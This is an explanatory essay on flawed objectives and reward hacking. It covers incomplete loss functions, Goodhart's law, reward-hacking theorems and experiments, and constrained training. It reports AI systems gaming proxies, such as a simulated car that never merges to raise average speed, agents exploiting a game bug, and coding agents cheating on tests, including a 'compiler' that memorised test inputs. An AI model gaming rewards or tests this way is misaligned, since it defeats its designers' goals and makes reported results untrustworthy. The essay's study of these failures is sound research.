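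Finally, people disagree about what matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite results in economics showing that no coherent social welfare function, a formula for how well a whole society is doing, can rest only on each person's view of their own welfare. Somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and it will conflict with some people's values. More careful thought by the designer would have prevented the failure in the boat race, but it can't settle a disagreement about values.

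### What fills the gaps in a contract

Suppose the owner of the boxes hires a woman to carry them under a contract that pays her per box and doesn't mention vases. When a vase appears, she walks around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that law and custom add implied terms to her contract. If she breaks the vase, the owner may charge her for it or fire her, other employers may hear about it, and she will probably feel guilty. If she and the owner disagree about a gap, a court can decide what the contract requires. Both know this in advance, so they can safely sign an incomplete contract. The implied terms also protect her, because she doesn't have to finish the job if the owner locks her out.

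When a loss function leaves something out, no judge steps in during training to work out what the designer must have meant, as a court might with a contract. Anything missing from the formula has a weight of exactly zero. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need systems that can predict how a community would judge an action and count any disapproval against it. They reject building in a fixed list of norms, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

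Implied terms do not fill every gap for human workers, however. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give two examples from economics: teachers whose pay depends on test scores have an incentive to spend less time on creative problem-solving, and mechanics whose pay depends on completed repairs have an incentive to recommend unnecessary ones. These incentives exist even though teachers and mechanics are subject to the same courts and customs as the woman with the boxes. Implied terms probably work best when a breach is easy to see, and a broken vase is much easier to see than a neglected lesson. The economists Bengt Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed salary than to reward only the measurable part of a job.

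Wang and Huang apply Holmström and Milgrom's theory to AI systems. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and the designer's tests cover only some of them. The agent's behaviour depends partly on the tests and partly on the designer's real goal. For example, suppose there are two equally important aspects, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort:

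| What drives the agent | Effort on the tested aspect | Effort on the untested aspect | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's goal alone | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| The goal and the test equally | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| The test alone | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The loss is mild as long as the designer's goal has some influence. A tested aspect can get more than the ideal effort even when the tests give it less weight than the designer would, though Wang and Huang also claim that it always gets less. If the test in the middle row gave its aspect a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, the agent would still spend 78 units on it, above the ideal of 50, because the untested aspect has lost even more weight.

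### A world of limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the case where the designer's real goal has influence only through the written objective. In its model, a person's utility depends on L attributes of the world and increases with each of them, but the objective depends on only J of these attributes, where J is less than L. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource that they all share, and each attribute has a minimum. The system gradually changes the world, moving towards the highest value of the objective that the resource allows.

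Their example is a service that recommends videos, articles or posts. Its utility is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

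Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the service starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. This uses the whole resource, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. If the optimiser raises the two attributes in the objective equally, at the equal expense of the other two, the service passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Utility |
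|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimiser raises utility a lot. Because of the squares, each further gain in revenue requires giving up more diversity. At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much. By the third row the loss equals the gain, and by the fifth it is seven times as large. The optimiser continues anyway, because the objective gives diversity no weight. A designer who watched only the objective would see it improve at every step, including the last, which raises the objective by 1% and lowers utility by 12%.

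Choosing a different pair of attributes for the objective would not help. The service would still end with the chosen pair at 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a utility of 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises the last row of the table. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the system has settled on the state with the highest possible objective, but some omitted attribute is above its minimum.
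2. Lower that attribute slightly. The objective stays the same, because it does not depend on this attribute.
3. This frees some of the resource. Use it to raise an attribute that does appear in the objective, and the objective goes up.
4. The original state therefore did not have the highest possible objective, which contradicts step 1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this might not be bad for the person, since the gains elsewhere could outweigh the losses. Their second theorem gives a condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For every level of utility, however low, the set of states that the resource allows and that are at least that good must be compact, ignoring the minimums for now. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, optimising any objective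 that omits an attribute will eventually push utility down to any given level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, then for at least one incomplete objective the system can keep optimising while utility repeatedly returns to some fixed level or higher.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates the condition with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the objective is happiness alone. Happiness can never rise above about 4.3, however far beauty falls, so each further reduction in beauty adds almost nothing to happiness. The optimiser still lowers beauty to its minimum. Utility ends at about −5.7 if that minimum is −10, and at about −95.7 if it is −100.

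The recommender can't go this badly wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that it meets the conditions of their second theorem, but their model requires resource use to increase with every attribute, and squares increase only when the numbers being squared are positive. Lowering diversity from 0 to −1 would use some of the resource instead of freeing it. Even without a floor, then, the optimiser would stop at zero, leaving utility at 14.1.

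### When an omission does little harm

In many real cases, the omitted attributes cannot fall very far. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty have a minimum of zero, so optimising happiness always ends with happiness at about 4.25, beauty at 0 and utility at about 4.25. This lowers utility from 6 if both attributes start at 3, but raises it from 4 if both start at 2. Neth concludes that the second theorem is too weak to explain why optimising an incomplete objective does harm in practice, because it describes only what would happen if the minimums were low enough.

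He also considers the condition too strict because it excludes every case with a limit to how bad things can get. To show this, he maps the utility of each state into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. The compactness condition then fails, but the optimiser still sacrifices all the beauty.

Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, optimising the incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off than they are today. The condition is more useful than compactness because it concerns the actual starting point and minimums. It is also plausible when an omitted attribute matters a lot. For example, a university department that published more and more papers of no significance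 would probably be doing worse research than it does today.

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the recommender, a state with well-being at zero and the other three attributes at 5.8 has a utility of 17.3, which is better than the starting 16. The same is true with diversity at zero, so Actual Balance fails. The optimiser still ends at a utility of 14.1 because it reduces both attributes to zero. Harm would also follow if every possible state with all the omitted attributes at their minimum were worse than the present one.

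The attributes also might not compete. Step 3 of the proof works only if lowering one attribute makes room for another. If diversity and revenue each had a separate limit, lowering diversity would not make room for more revenue. Optimising revenue would then not push diversity down, but it would not protect it either. Similarly, the robot is a threat to a vase on its route, because going around it takes longer, but not to a vase in the corner. Attributes can even support each other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research suggesting that maximising clicks in the short term may damage users' long-term engagement with a social network, which Facebook has acknowledged. A service that optimised revenue over several years might therefore protect some things that maximising clicks would sacrifice.

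Even when attributes do compete, sacrificing one for another may be worthwhile. In another of Neth's examples, utility is x + 2y, the resource constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the objective is y alone. A unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the resource, so the person would want x at its minimum.

A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS remarked that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument relied heavily on these "strict increase" assumptions and that their paper barely discussed the intuition behind them. In an older, informal version of the argument, which Neth quotes, Stuart Russell makes the more cautious claim that a system will "often" set the variables missing from its objective to extreme values.

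Another NeurIPS reviewer rejected the whole set-up because it assumes a system that can perform arbitrary tasks. The reviewer argued that, in practice, engineers build AI for specific, limited tasks and test the objective until the system performs acceptably. This objection has weakened as developers have given AI agents many tools, but it still applies to systems that only label cases. A program that sorts photographs does not use money or attention, so it has no resource to divert from whatever its loss omits, and neither theorem applies.

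The loss function for a labelling system usually leaves out how much worse some mistakes are than others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as gorillas. A loss that gives every wrong label the same penalty counts this error as no worse than confusing two breeds of dog. Training therefore does no more to prevent the offensive error than any other, although it doesn't push the system towards that error the way it pushes the recommender towards zero diversity.

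The distinction becomes less clear once an institution acts on the labels. The library's model only produces numbers, but staff have time for just 200 calls, so calling one reader means not calling another. Scarcity then matters again, although the harm is limited by what 200 phone calls can do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper contains no experiments, and its theorems describe what happens in the long run without specifying how long that is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They consider it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. Within Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the bad outcome can be avoided in some cases, for example if the system can hold the omitted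 attributes constant.

### Naming everything and weighing it wrongly

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that even if designers listed every attribute people care about, this would not be enough. They study objectives that rise with every attribute, as people's real values do, but may trade the attributes off differently. A state is efficient if raising any attribute would mean lowering another. If the set of possible states is bounded, then for every efficient state, including the one people like least, some objective of this kind leads to it.

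One example from the literature is a restaurant run by an AI agent whose objective increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, the agent can buy better ingredients or serve more people. The objective can still be highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest.

In the recommender, suppose the designers include all four attributes but give revenue 100 times the weight of the others. They could do this accidentally by recording revenue in cents instead of dollars. The optimiser would push revenue almost to 10 and leave the other three attributes at about 0.1 each, for a utility of 10.3. This is worse than the 14.1 that resulted from omitting diversity and well-being.

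Cross and colleagues stress that they proved only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. In this example, a designer who did not know the right weights and made them equal would get the best possible result.

### Choosing an objective is a moral choice

The recommender's utility function, the standard of success so far, gives a unit of ad revenue the same value as a unit of community well-being. A company might accept that, but its users have little reason to. If users care only about the other three attributes, their total starts at 15, peaks at 15.8 when revenue and engagement quality are at about 3.2, and returns to 15 when all four attributes are at 5. That last state has the highest utility in the model, but it is no better for users than the starting point, because the whole gain of 4 has gone to revenue. Shareholders would still want the optimiser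 to continue. The theorems apply to a given utility function and can't determine whose it should be.

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) argues that choosing an objective involves value judgements. Someone has to decide which goals count, how much each is worth and whose interests to include. A board of directors might use the company's earnings to pay dividends, while a board with union representatives might spend more on wages. Either board could call its plan optimal. People outside the company, such as those who live downstream of its factory, may suffer harms that neither plan includes, and may not know about them.

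Omissions from a loss function can be careless or deliberate. Suppose a shirt company looks for the cheapest supply of textiles and finds it at a factory with dangerous working conditions. The company may not have known about the conditions, or it may have known and left them out of the loss function to present the choice as a neutral calculation. The loss function is the same in both cases, so assigning responsibility requires evidence of what the people who wrote it knew.

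Designers also have to decide whether a value belongs in the objective or in a constraint, a limit that every acceptable solution must respect. A constraint gives no reason to do better than the minimum. If a city requires a new housing development to include a certain number of rent-stabilised flats, a developer who maximises profit will tend to build exactly that number. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. Private companies could maximise profit while guaranteeing some access for poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency could maximise access within a budget. Both plans include access and money, but they could result in very different bus services. Making a value the sole objective can also be a mistake, because a car designed only to be safe would never move.

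Calling a decision "optimal" therefore does not justify it. Laufer and colleagues point out that replacing "maximise" with "minimise" in the same problem gives an equally optimal solution with the opposite result. Someone can present any decision as optimal, including one they have already made, by choosing a narrow enough list of options and a suitable formula.

All of this also applies to decisions people make without a formula. A manager who chooses the dangerous factory by instinct makes the same moral choice but leaves less evidence of it. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias in the hospital algorithm to its target partly because they knew what the target was. Laufer and colleagues recommend documenting how organisations use optimisation, so that outsiders can hold them to account. For the shirt company, documenting the formula would not be enough, because it omits working conditions.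 The company would also have to record what it considered and decided to leave out.

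## Does a stronger optimiser make a flawed objective worse?

In the recommender example, utility peaked when the objective reached 10 and then fell. An optimiser too weak to push the objective past 10 would have served people better than one that maximised it.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a stronger optimiser could often make a flawed objective worse. Even when the specification is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution that nobody intended, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to the intended outcome. The boat-racing agent from the previous section is a well-known early example. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), it hit the same three targets each time they reappeared and scored about 20% more than human players on average.

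### When a higher score means a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J(π) be the expected total that a policy π earns under the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, and let J′(π) be what it earns under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π₁ and π₂ such that switching from π₁ to π₂ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward:

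J′(π₂) > J′(π₁) and J(π₂) < J(π₁)

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a fixed reward for each room:

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes: the proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

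The two safe cases depend on the robot having only eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. Suppose that in the first case it can also clean a room on only some days. If it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic every second day, it averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. If it instead cleans the attic every day and never the kitchen, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, across all randomised policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

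Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, so the definition is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular proxy is. One badly ranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Whether harm occurs depends on the path training takes. Suppose a library has ten staff hours a day to divide between reminder calls (x) and helping readers at the desk (y). The proxy is 2x + y and the true value is x + 2y. Starting from zero hours of each, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to add two hours of calls for every hour at the desk. Both measures rise until the hours run out, at x = 6.7 and y = 3.3, where the true value is 13.3. After that, the proxy can rise only if calls replace desk work, and the true value falls to 10 by the time the proxy reaches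 its maximum of 20. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same process for reinforcement learning in general. Each time the path reaches a limit, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

The library still ends up better off than if no staff had worked, although it would have done better if they had stopped earlier. "Worse" can therefore mean worse than at an earlier stage of training or worse than without the optimiser.

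### Why a high correlation is not enough

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the second meaning. They observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in the behaviour the designers have in mind. They therefore require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

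A proxy's correlation with the true reward covers only the cases used to calculate it, and an optimiser can seek out cases that were rare among them. Suppose a log of ordinary behaviour contains 1,000 moments. In 499 of them the proxy and the true reward are both 1, and in another 499 they are both −1. In the remaining two, the proxy is 3 and the true reward is −3. The correlation across the log is 0.96. If an optimiser maximises the proxy and can produce moments like the last two at will, it produces them all the time, and the true reward falls from an average of about 0 to −3.

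Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in several simulations. The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy in every one, but training on the proxy alone made things much worse:

| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
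| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

(The numbers are true rewards, and those closer to zero are better. The rows use different scales.)

### Nine flawed rewards and larger models

These three simulations come from an earlier experiment that varied the strength of the optimiser. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used them along with Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. They wrote a true reward for each task and built nine flawed proxies, which they sorted into three types:

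- **Misweighting:** the proxy contains the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance.
- **Ontological error:** the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same concept.
- **Scope error:** the proxy measures the right quantity, but only in some places or at some times.

They trained agents on each proxy and varied the networks' parameter counts by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulation.

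| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | misweighting | no | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed replaces commute time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | monitors speed only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
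| Pandemic | gives health too little weight | misweighting | no | no |
| Pandemic | ignores political cost | ontological | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | misweighting | no | no |
| Riverraid | rewards survival without shooting, not points | ontological | no | no |
| Insulin | health risk replaces cost | ontological | yes | no |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, including one of the four with misweighted rewards and three of the four with ontological errors. However, the researchers designed the rewards by hand, and nine cases are too few to show that one type of error is safer than another.

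In the highway case, software controls a car joining from a side road, and simulated human drivers control the cars already on the highway. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. Smaller models merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger models stop the car on the ramp and never merge, which can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and a twentieth on the ramp. If the twentieth car merges and everyone slows to 22 metres per second, the average is 22. If it stays stopped and the others drive at 25, the average is 23.75, even though the people in the stopped car never get to work.

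Pan and colleagues call a sudden change like this a phase transition. Below a certain model size, the trend in true reward gives no sign that a slightly larger model will behave differently. They tried to detect the change by comparing each model's actions with those of a smaller model that people had checked. Every detector they reported results for had an AUC below 0.6 on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would give 0.5.

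In the pandemic case, larger models imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals filled up. This kept both infections and the average level of restrictions low, but the public would have seen strict rules without an obvious reason for them. In the insulin case, the larger models' treatments carried a lower risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers judged the treatments by their cost to a patient who needs the cheapest one, and found that the larger models' treatments cost more overall. At the prices they used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, such a treatment saves money only if it uses fewer than about 4,200 extra units for each visit it avoids. The larger models in this 2022 experiment therefore did worse only by a standard that many patients would reject. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulation with health as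 the true reward and a proxy that gave too much weight to the cost of insulin.

Pan and colleagues also tested forms of strength other than model size. In the traffic simulation, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while leaving the proxy about the same. In the pandemic simulation, more testing for infection had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that gave too little weight to smoothness improved both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. That proxy counts as harmless in the table, where only model size varies.

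### What the harmless cases have in common

In the other Riverraid case, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger models shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Better flying increased both rewards, unlike stopping the car on the ramp, which increased only the proxy. A flawed reward probably does little harm when the easiest way to score well on it also serves the true goal. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

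The correlation between the proxy and the true reward explains part of the difference. Pan and colleagues found no hacking where this correlation was very high, and the most where it was negative. Hacking also occurred where the correlation was clearly positive but not very high. The correlation was lower in trained agents than in agents at the start of training, so a designer who checked it early would overestimate it.

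It also matters whether the intended behaviour earns enough reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied two small language models that solved problems honestly for part of their training and could then return to hacking. The researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. When the problems were easier, one of the models never returned to hacking.

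### Does the trend hold in newer systems?

Pan and colleagues treated larger models and longer training as two forms of what they called optimisation power. In newer systems, the two often have different effects.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images, or to refuse if answering would be unsafe. One flawed reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. A much larger model then judged the results. As the trained models grew from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, the share of responses it classed as hacking fell:

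| Parameters | Responses classed as hacking |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

This is the opposite of the 2022 trend, but the flawed reward still did harm at the largest size. The judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses as worse than those the model gave before this training. A better reward, which also looked for keywords from a reference answer, improved average quality at every size. The judge belongs to the same model family as the models it graded and may miss some of the same errors they do.

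Yao and colleagues also compared training algorithms, using an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. In the smallest model, the algorithm that raised the reward most slowly produced the least hacking. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, one of the two faster algorithms had the lowest hacking rate, so the speed of optimisation doesn't reliably predict hacking either.

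In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together. The researchers measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. More capable models had smaller gaps, but giving an agent more attempts to improve its code did not reliably close the gap and in several settings widened it. The largest gaps were on long tasks.

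This gap also includes failures that involve no gaming. A weak programmer who tries to build a whole database may get each feature working but not the combination. The stronger models' smaller gaps may therefore reflect skill as much as a lower tendency to exploit the tests. Some cases were clearly exploits, however, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), where agents can pass only by cheating, more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found exploits in 0.6% of runs by one DeepSeek model and 13.9% of runs by a related model whose later training relied on reinforcement learning, though the two also differ in other parts of that training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization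 and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, a pattern closer to the 2022 result.

Two recent surveys draw different conclusions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that the risk grows directly with capability, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from comparisons between models. The second position fits the evidence better. Larger models can find exploits that smaller ones miss, but they are also better at the intended task, and either effect can be larger. The evidence is stronger that additional training or search against a flawed reward can do harm, though it doesn't always.

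### The argument for limiting optimisation

Maier and colleagues use the same concern to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI:

1. Approximation, estimation and optimisation errors keep a trained model from fully satisfying its objective, even if the objective is right.
2. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developer wants.
3. Under strong optimisation, the resulting gap can make further progress on the objective harmful. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.
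4. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit, for example by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model.

The first step is true but weaker than it seems, because an error can be above zero and still be tiny. With a flawed objective, some of these errors can help. The small highway models merged properly because they were not capable enough to find the exploit. Stopping training early and restricting model size work the same way, by deliberately keeping optimisation and approximation error high. Maier and colleagues note that estimation error is different, because unrepresentative data change the objective itself.

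In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how models' errors change as the models grow. They asked models the same questions many times and split the errors into bias (giving the same wrong answer each time) and variance (giving different answers). Larger models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate an optimiser, and bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew.

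These tasks had no serious flaw in their objectives. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the objective is flawed, the error from the flaw would come to dominate as the other errors shrink. This prediction would support the second and third steps if it held, but they did not test it. Maier and colleagues also claim that strong optimisation is liable to produce systems that pursue the wrong goal and resist correction. The results of Hägele and colleagues count against this claim, because a model that fails differently each time is not steadily pursuing any goal.

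The third step relies on theorems about extreme cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is very large. Suppose a designer picks the candidate with the highest score, and each score is a true value between 0 and 10 plus an error. If the errors never exceed 1, searching more candidates keeps helping. If instead one candidate in 10,000 has an error between 100 and 1,000,000 and the rest have none, the highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an average true value of about 9.1. Among a million candidates, about 100 have huge errors, and the winner is the one with the largest. Its true value averages 5, no better than a random pick. If large errors tend to go with low true values, the average is even lower.

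El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when extra optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. They find that dropping it does not change the type of outcome when very large values of both are rare enough.

Maier and colleagues consider the strong form a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects that the objective leaves out. But they say nobody can measure how often it is very large. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the worst case likely. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine rewards did no harm as models grew. There may also be no single point beyond which stronger optimisation makes results worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language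 Models* (2025) had models generate many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy reward. As the number of answers increased, the true reward fell in some cases, but in others it fell or stalled and then recovered.

The fourth step also has a practical difficulty. If nobody can locate the breaking point, developers cannot use the argument to decide where to set the limit, and setting it far too low would give up benefits like those in the early rows of the recommender table.

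Laidlaw and colleagues tested a different kind of limit, which penalises a policy for straying from the situations that the base policy normally reaches. With the best version of the penalty, true reward in the traffic simulation was −1.15 thousand, compared with −2.28 thousand for the base policy and −57.38 thousand for training on the proxy without a limit. In the insulin simulation, the corresponding figures were −47.6 thousand, −72.6 thousand and −599.0 thousand. This limit is easier to place because it starts from behaviour that people already accept. However, these figures come from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer with only the proxy could not choose the strength that way.

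## Can designers repair a loss function by adding what is missing?

Weakening the optimiser leaves the flaw in the objective. A more direct repair is to write the missing consideration in, which is easiest when the designer knows what it is and can measure it. Suppose the library learns that reminder calls annoy some readers. The desk counts complaints, and the library has three models to choose from:

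| Model | Late returns missed per month | Complaints per month |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

On missed returns alone, the library would choose A. It could add a penalty, which gives each complaint a weight c, and choose the model with the lowest value of

missed late returns + c × complaints

Or it could set a constraint of at most 5 complaints and choose the model that misses the fewest late returns within that limit, which is B. No value of the penalty c would select B, because B scores better than A only if c is above 1, and better than C only if c is below 0.5.

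### Penalties, constraints and moving multipliers

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They prove that the library's difficulty can also arise in a smooth problem, with every penalty leading to a solution that either breaks the limit or gives up more performance than the limit requires. If the problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), a suitable penalty exists under mild conditions. But training a neural network is rarely a convex problem, and designers rarely know the right penalty weight in advance.

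A designer cannot list every possible network and strike out those that break the limit. A common method instead adjusts the weight during training. Write L for the original loss, g for the measured quantity and ε for its limit. Training lowers

L + λ(g − ε)

and regularly updates the multiplier λ by adding η(g − ε), where η is a step size, without letting λ fall below zero. If the limit is 5 complaints, η is 0.1 and the current model draws 9, λ rises by 0.4. If a later model draws 3, λ falls by 0.2. A penalty is the special case in which η is zero and λ never moves.

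Ramirez and colleagues compared the two methods on a small classification task, in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, as penalty weights and as step sizes for the moving multiplier. The 14 smallest penalty weights left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, so none produced an average of 70%. With the moving multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a penalty that worked, but each trial requires a full training run.

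The multiplier doesn't always settle on one value. In the library example, it would rise until model C looked best, then fall until A did, and training would keep switching between the two without selecting B. Ramirez and colleagues' smooth example has the same problem, and they fixed it by damping the multiplier's movements.

They also argue that constraints make designers more accountable. Raising the limit from 5 complaints to 8 is an obvious change to the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight has a similar effect but can look like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit mild preferences, where no particular level separates acceptable from unacceptable.

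Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, show how many practical requirements fit this form. Each one limits how often a model says yes or no on some set of cases, and the set can differ from the main training data:

| Requirement | Cases that count | Example of a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | all customers, without labels | select at most 10% for a printed catalogue |
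| Fairness | the members of two groups | say yes to one group at least 80% as often as to the other |
| Recall | cases known to be positive | find at least 90% of them |
| Low churn | any cases, without labels | differ from the previous model on only a small share |
| No embarrassing errors | a list of such cases | classify a set proportion correctly |

Low churn reduces the number of labels needed to check that a new model is an improvement. Suppose the old model is right 70% of the time and the new one 75%. If they disagree on only 5% of cases, labelling about a dozen of the disagreements is enough to show that the new model is better. If they disagree on 55%, it takes closer to 1,000.

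Goh and colleagues tested training under such constraints at Google, on a model that decides whether to show users part of an interface. The new model had to find at least as many true positives as the old one while changing few of its decisions. They compared it with an ordinary model whose threshold they had adjusted to find enough true positives. The constrained model changed fewer of the old model's decisions and was at least as accurate.

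Constraints can fail on new data. In one version of the Google model, churn matched the limit almost exactly on the training data, but less closely on held-out data. The researchers suspect overfitting. They also warn that if designers require a model to classify particular embarrassing cases correctly, there may be no model that satisfies every constraint.

In later work on language models, *IR³* (2026) proposes a constraint on reward hacking. The method infers a reward from the model's behaviour and splits it into a legitimate part and a part linked to hacking. The constraint's weight increases when the hacking part exceeds a ceiling. The method can only suppress hacking that it has identified.

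The designer always has to choose a measure and set a level for it. The library's limit on complaints protects readers who complain, but not those who quietly stop borrowing books.

### When one mistake costs more than another

Sometimes the designer knows exactly what the loss function leaves out. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of pneumonia is p, the expected loss is 99p without an alarm and 1 − p with one. Raising the alarm is better when 99p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 1%.

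Designers often build such a ratio into training by multiplying the loss on each pneumonia case by 99. The network's best output is then no longer p but

99p / (99p + 1 − p)

This equals 50% when p is 1%, 92% when p is 10% and 99% when p is 50%. Raising the alarm when this value is above 50% therefore gives the same decisions as the 1% rule. The designer can also train with the ordinary loss and apply the formula to the network's outputs afterwards. If both networks learned the same thing about each X-ray, the two methods would give the same results.

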